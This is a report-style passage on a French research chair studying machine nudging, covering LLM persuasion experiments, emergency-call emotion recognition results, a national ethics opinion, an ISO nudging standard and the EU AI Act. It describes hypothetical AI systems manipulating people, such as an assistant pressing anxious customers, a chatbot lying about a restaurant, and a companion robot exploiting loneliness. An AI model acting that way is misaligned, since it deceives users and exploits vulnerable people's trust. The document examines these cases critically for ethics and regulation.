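Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, overcome the main handicap of the chair's devices because they can compose their own replies and answer objections. *ChatGPT et la rhétorique* (Heard, 2025) reviews two experiments on how well they persuade. In the first, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had about 900 people debate online with either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received personal information about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that people would move towards its side by 81.7 per cent compared with a human opponent, which would turn an even chance into one of about 65 per cent. The margin of error was wide, from 26 to 161 per cent, and GPT-4's advantage was smaller without the information. In the second, Costello and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot argue with people about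 a conspiracy theory they believed in. Their belief fell by 20 per cent on average and stayed lower for at least two months. Heard points out that the debates were artificial and that GPT-4 had already changed by the time the results appeared. The model is now several generations old. The debates also took place in writing, so they do not measure the effect of a voice. But participants recognised the machine about three-quarters of the time, and it was still more persuasive than the human debaters. Adults' supposed reluctance to take advice from a machine may therefore matter much less once the machine can respond to what they say.

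## What has the chair contributed to emotion recognition and to rules on machine influence?

The chair funded research on real emergency calls. Software recognised emotion much less reliably in these calls than in actors' voices. Its contribution to rules is harder to isolate, because Devillers did most of that work on a national ethics committee and in standards bodies. There is little sign that the chair finished the evaluation measures it promised.

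### How software labels a voice

To build an emotion recognition system, people first listen to recordings, divide the speech into short segments and label each one with an emotion such as fear or anger. A neural network then learns which patterns of sound go with which label, and researchers test it on speakers who were not in the training recordings.

In their 2021 study, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues turned each segment into a spectrogram, a picture of the voice's energy at each frequency over time, and cut it into three-second pieces. One part of their neural network detected local patterns in the picture, and another processed the sequence of patterns forwards and backwards. The network then gave each emotion a probability, and the researchers combined the results for the pieces into one answer for the segment. They did not give the network a transcript.

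They scored the system by average recall. Recall is the share of the segments with a given label that the software gets right, so for four emotions:

average recall = (recall for anger + recall for fear + recall for positive + recall for neutral) / 4

This measure prevents a common label from dominating the score. Of the 4,825 segments in the emergency-call data, 3,382 were neutral. A program that labelled every segment neutral would be right 70 per cent of the time, but its average recall would be 25 per cent, the same as random guessing.

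Emotion recognition software could help a machine choose when to nudge someone. A voice assistant selling insurance, for example, could press harder when a customer sounds anxious. An auditor could run the same software on recordings of the assistant to check whether it presses anxious customers more than calm ones. Neither use requires the software to be right every time, because a small advantage over guessing adds up over a million conversations. A call handler deciding how to treat one frightened caller needs the software to be much more reliable.

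### Actors and emergency callers

The emergency recordings, known as CEMO, contain about 20 hours of conversations between callers and a French medical service. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues compared them with the improvised part of IEMOCAP, a standard research corpus of ten professional actors recorded at the University of Southern California. The same network design, trained separately on each corpus, reached an average recall of 63 per cent on the actors and 45.6 per cent on the callers.

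However, the actors' set of emotions included sadness where the callers' set included fear. When the researchers tested the network only on separating anger from neutral speech, which both corpora contain, it scored 81.1 per cent on the actors and 76.9 per cent on the callers, against 50 per cent for guessing. Real calls were still harder, but the difference in emotions may explain part of the 17-point gap in the original tests.

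The difficulty has several causes. The 2021 test covered 485 callers, so the network had to process far more voices than in the actors' corpus, with much less speech from each. Segments averaged 1.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 for the actors, and came over a telephone line. Callers also mix emotions, such as fear for a relative and annoyance at the handler's questions, so the annotators could give a segment two labels. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* adds that accents, colds, alcohol and medication altered some of the voices.

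Deschamps-Berger and colleagues also trained the network on the actors and tested it on the callers. Its score for telling anger from neutral speech fell from 76.9 to 61.9 per cent, which removed more than half of its advantage over guessing. They could not separate the effect of acting from that of language, since the actors spoke English and the callers French. Either way, a good score on a standard corpus is weak evidence of how well a product will perform on a French helpline.

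### Adding the words

In *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in an Emergency Call Center*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2023) combined the sound of the calls with transcripts. They further trained two existing models on CEMO, one originally trained on 3,000 hours of French speech and the other on a large collection of French text. The table gives recall in per cent for the larger versions.

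| Input | Anger | Fear | Neutral | Positive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 88.4 | 75.4 |
| Words only | 61.0 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| Both, averaging the two models' answers | 79.7 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| Both, with cross-attention | 82.4 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 87.9 | 79.4 |

With cross-attention, each model uses the other's output to weight the parts of a segment. This beat simple averaging by only 0.4 points, so most of the benefit came from using both voice and words. The combination scored 4 points more than the voice alone and 9 more than the words alone. Compared with the voice alone, cross-attention raised recall by almost 11 points for anger but by less than 2 for fear, probably the most important emotion in an emergency.

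The researchers changed the test as well as the models between the 45.6 and 79.4 per cent results, so the rise over two years is not a reliable measure of progress. In 2023, they used 1,056 segments for each emotion and selected segments whose labels the annotators had agreed on. This removed many of the ambiguous cases that make real calls difficult.

The anger score may also partly reflect the network's ability to recognise call handlers instead of anger. There were too few angry callers, so the researchers added segments in which handlers sounded annoyed or impatient. In their later paper on context, they count only 417 segments of callers' anger in the whole corpus, which implies that more than 600 of the 1,056 anger segments came from handlers. Only six handlers had any segments labelled as anger. Testing on new speakers stops the network from relying on a particular voice, but it could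 still rely on the handlers' different telephone line and professional vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias, and scoring callers and handlers separately would show how large it is.

Equal numbers of each emotion also hide the problem of false alarms. Anger accounts for about 24 of every 1,000 caller segments in the later count. If software caught 82 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everything else, it would raise about 20 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and a handler would soon learn to ignore it. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when the emotion is rare.

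People had also typed the transcripts by hand. A live system would need speech recognition, which makes mistakes, especially with distressed speakers on poor lines. The researchers said they would test this next.

### Context and the 2024 thesis

In *Multiscale Contextual Learning*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers tested whether software could use the earlier parts of a call as a human listener does. Adding the same speaker's previous turn raised the text model's average recall from 70.1 to 71.7 per cent. Adding neighbouring turns did not help the voice model. In a first set of tests, its best score was 75.4 per cent with context and 75.6 without. The researchers then trained the model on single segments before introducing context, and its best score was 76.2 per cent both with and without context.

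Context could still be useful. Limits on computing power restricted the voice model to about 6.5 seconds of sound, so it could not use the whole call as context. Anger followed anger 68 per cent of the time, which should have been a useful clue, and sustained anger is what a handler would most expect such a system to detect. Yet the model recognised only 58.7 per cent of angry segments that came after another angry one, compared with 89.5 per cent of those that came after fear.

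Deschamps-Berger brought this research together in his 2024 thesis, and the chair paid for his doctorate. According to his curriculum vitae, the doctoral work also covered mixed emotions, which a system limited to one label cannot represent. The paper on combining voice and words credits only a national computing centre, but his curriculum vitae lists the paper among his doctoral publications. The chair therefore contributed much of the analysis but not the corpus, which Devillers and others had described by 2005.

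Deschamps-Berger now develops emotion detection for the customer-service company Diabolocom, so speech emotion recognition in 2025 and 2026 is a commercial technology as well as a research problem. The CEMO scores come from models from 2021 to 2023, and newer models may do better. But they would still need labels that people agree on, and CEMO's annotators agreed only moderately on callers' emotions (kappa 0.54) and less on handlers' (0.35).

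### The conference and Opinion No. 3

The public conference with the Collège des Bernardins is clearly the chair's own work, since it followed their joint study. LISN announced it as a discussion of the ethical issues raised by "linguistic and affective nudge" in conversations with chatbots and robots, and of the consequences for society. The conference brought the chair's subject to a wider audience, but the announcement contains no recommendations or rules.

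The most detailed ethical guidance came from CNPEN, the French national pilot committee for digital ethics, of which Devillers was a member. In July 2019, before the chair began, the prime minister had asked for an inquiry into conversational agents. In September 2021, the committee unanimously adopted its Opinion No. 3, *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents*, which contains thirteen recommendations, ten design principles and eleven research questions.

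CNPEN distinguishes direct manipulation, which uses false or skewed information, from indirect manipulation through nudging. It considers nudging "not necessarily morally wrong" but calls manipulation morally problematic however useful it is. These positions are hard to reconcile if nudging is a form of manipulation. The most sensible reading is that every nudge by a machine needs a justification, and that some have one.

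CNPEN says the justification for a nudge depends on whether it serves the developer, the user or the community. Its example is a chatbot that refuses to order fast food for someone who has not exercised enough. The chatbot could claim that the restaurant has run out, or it could explain the medical advice. Both responses have the same aim, but only the explanation lets the user disagree. CNPEN also warns that what is good for most users may not be good for a particular one, and it makes developers responsible for balancing the two.

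One recommendation is that people should always know they are talking to a machine. CNPEN admits that this will not be enough, because some users become emotionally involved even when they know. The marble game supports that caution, since the children could see that Pepper was a robot and many still followed it. A document from Enssib, the French national library school, lists the recommendations, which include informing users about deliberate manipulation, avoiding malicious manipulation, controlling the use of conversational agents in toys and respecting vulnerable people.

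Devillers's role in the opinion is only partly documented. Sorbonne University's profile describes her as a committee member who worked on the prime minister's request about chatbots. She explained the recommendations to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, saying that designers should prevent patients from trusting a chatbot too much or confusing it with a qualified doctor, and that users should always be able to understand and change some of its settings. Her research probably informed the discussion, but the opinion is the work of the whole committee, not of the chair.

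It did have some later influence. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS, endorsed earlier recommendations from CNPEN and others in its opinion on attachment to social robots. The committee was concerned about emotional dependence, manipulation and people withdrawing from human company.

### A standard for nudging by AI

A technical standard could turn such principles into procedures that companies can follow and auditors can check. Devillers has worked on one since 2021 through AFNOR, the French standards body. According to the CCNE biography, she also convened AHG6, a group on AI-enhanced nudging within JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

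The early JTC 21 proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *AI-enhanced Nudging*, argued that AI nudges can be so subtle and widespread that existing law on personal data and unfair commercial practices is difficult to enforce. It promised requirements for responsible design, indicators, and methods for company self-assessment and outside audits. It excluded nudges that designers build into ordinary, predictable interfaces, because responsibility for those is easier to assign.

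That European project ended on 24 October 2022, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *AI-enhanced nudging*. A new international project on the subject began in April 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN. It produced a draft, ISO/IEC 25029. The DIN page gives 3 July to 3 September 2026 as the German public comment period and names JTC 21 as the responsible European committee, so the work has returned to Europe as an ISO/IEC draft.

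The summary of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* lists definitions, examples, guidelines, requirements and "key indicators", but not the methods for outside audits that appeared in the European proposal. If the full text also omits them, the standard will be much less useful to a regulator, because a company could document a careful design process without anyone measuring how its product affects people.

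Devillers helped to start work on the nudging standard, but the draft comes from international committees with many contributors. One is the ethicist Enrico Panai, whose funded work on the standard appears in StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai*. The standard has a limited connection to European law. In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI systems to support the AI Act, but the list in The European Files does not include nudging.

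### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans two kinds of harmful influence. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and the same condition about harm applies.

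These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (2025), James Davenport, who convenes another JTC 21 group, gives that date for prohibited uses.

Most of the chair's own nudges would fall outside them. The message about pollution from making electric cars is an open argument that the listener can reject. The anchoring in the marble game is closer to manipulation, and the listeners were young children, but losing a few marbles is not significant harm. A voice assistant that truthfully says most families choose the more expensive subscription would probably be legal too. But a companion robot that exploits an old man's loneliness to get him to hand over his savings would very likely break the law.

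The difficult cases involve many small nudges. An assistant could cost each user a few euros a month, or gradually make a child reluctant to switch it off, without any single sentence doing serious harm. The Act's recitals recognise that harm can accumulate over time, but someone would have to prove it, and an eight-minute experiment is too short to do that.

Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A commercial version of the software that labelled the children's states would therefore be banned in schools, although the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. In a call centre, the ban protects employees, so it generally covers software that tracks a handler's anger but does not cover software that tracks a customer's. The emergency system that Deschamps-Berger and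 colleagues envisaged would fall outside the ban because it would analyse callers, and it could also rely on the medical exception.

The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, which can include the voice. Software that reads only a transcript would probably fall outside the definition. On CEMO, emotion recognition from words alone came within about five points of recognition from the voice alone, so this could be a sizeable gap in the protection.

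Nothing indicates that the chair caused these rules. The Commission's draft already banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups when CNPEN adopted its opinion, which describes those bans. The final law added manipulative and deceptive techniques, but no evidence links that change to Devillers or her team.

### The promised evaluation measures

The chair delivered parts of the evaluation measures it had promised. The nudge score from the marble game is a simple measure of influence, and the recordings of adults provide labelled examples for software that might detect nudges. The CEMO studies give an auditor a realistic idea of how often emotion software makes mistakes.

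A regulator could not yet use any of these to test a product. Such a test would need a comparison group that hears no nudge, results for different kinds of listener and a threshold for unacceptable influence. The chair's published experiments do not set that threshold, and the closest follow-up to them is the set of indicators in the draft ISO standard.
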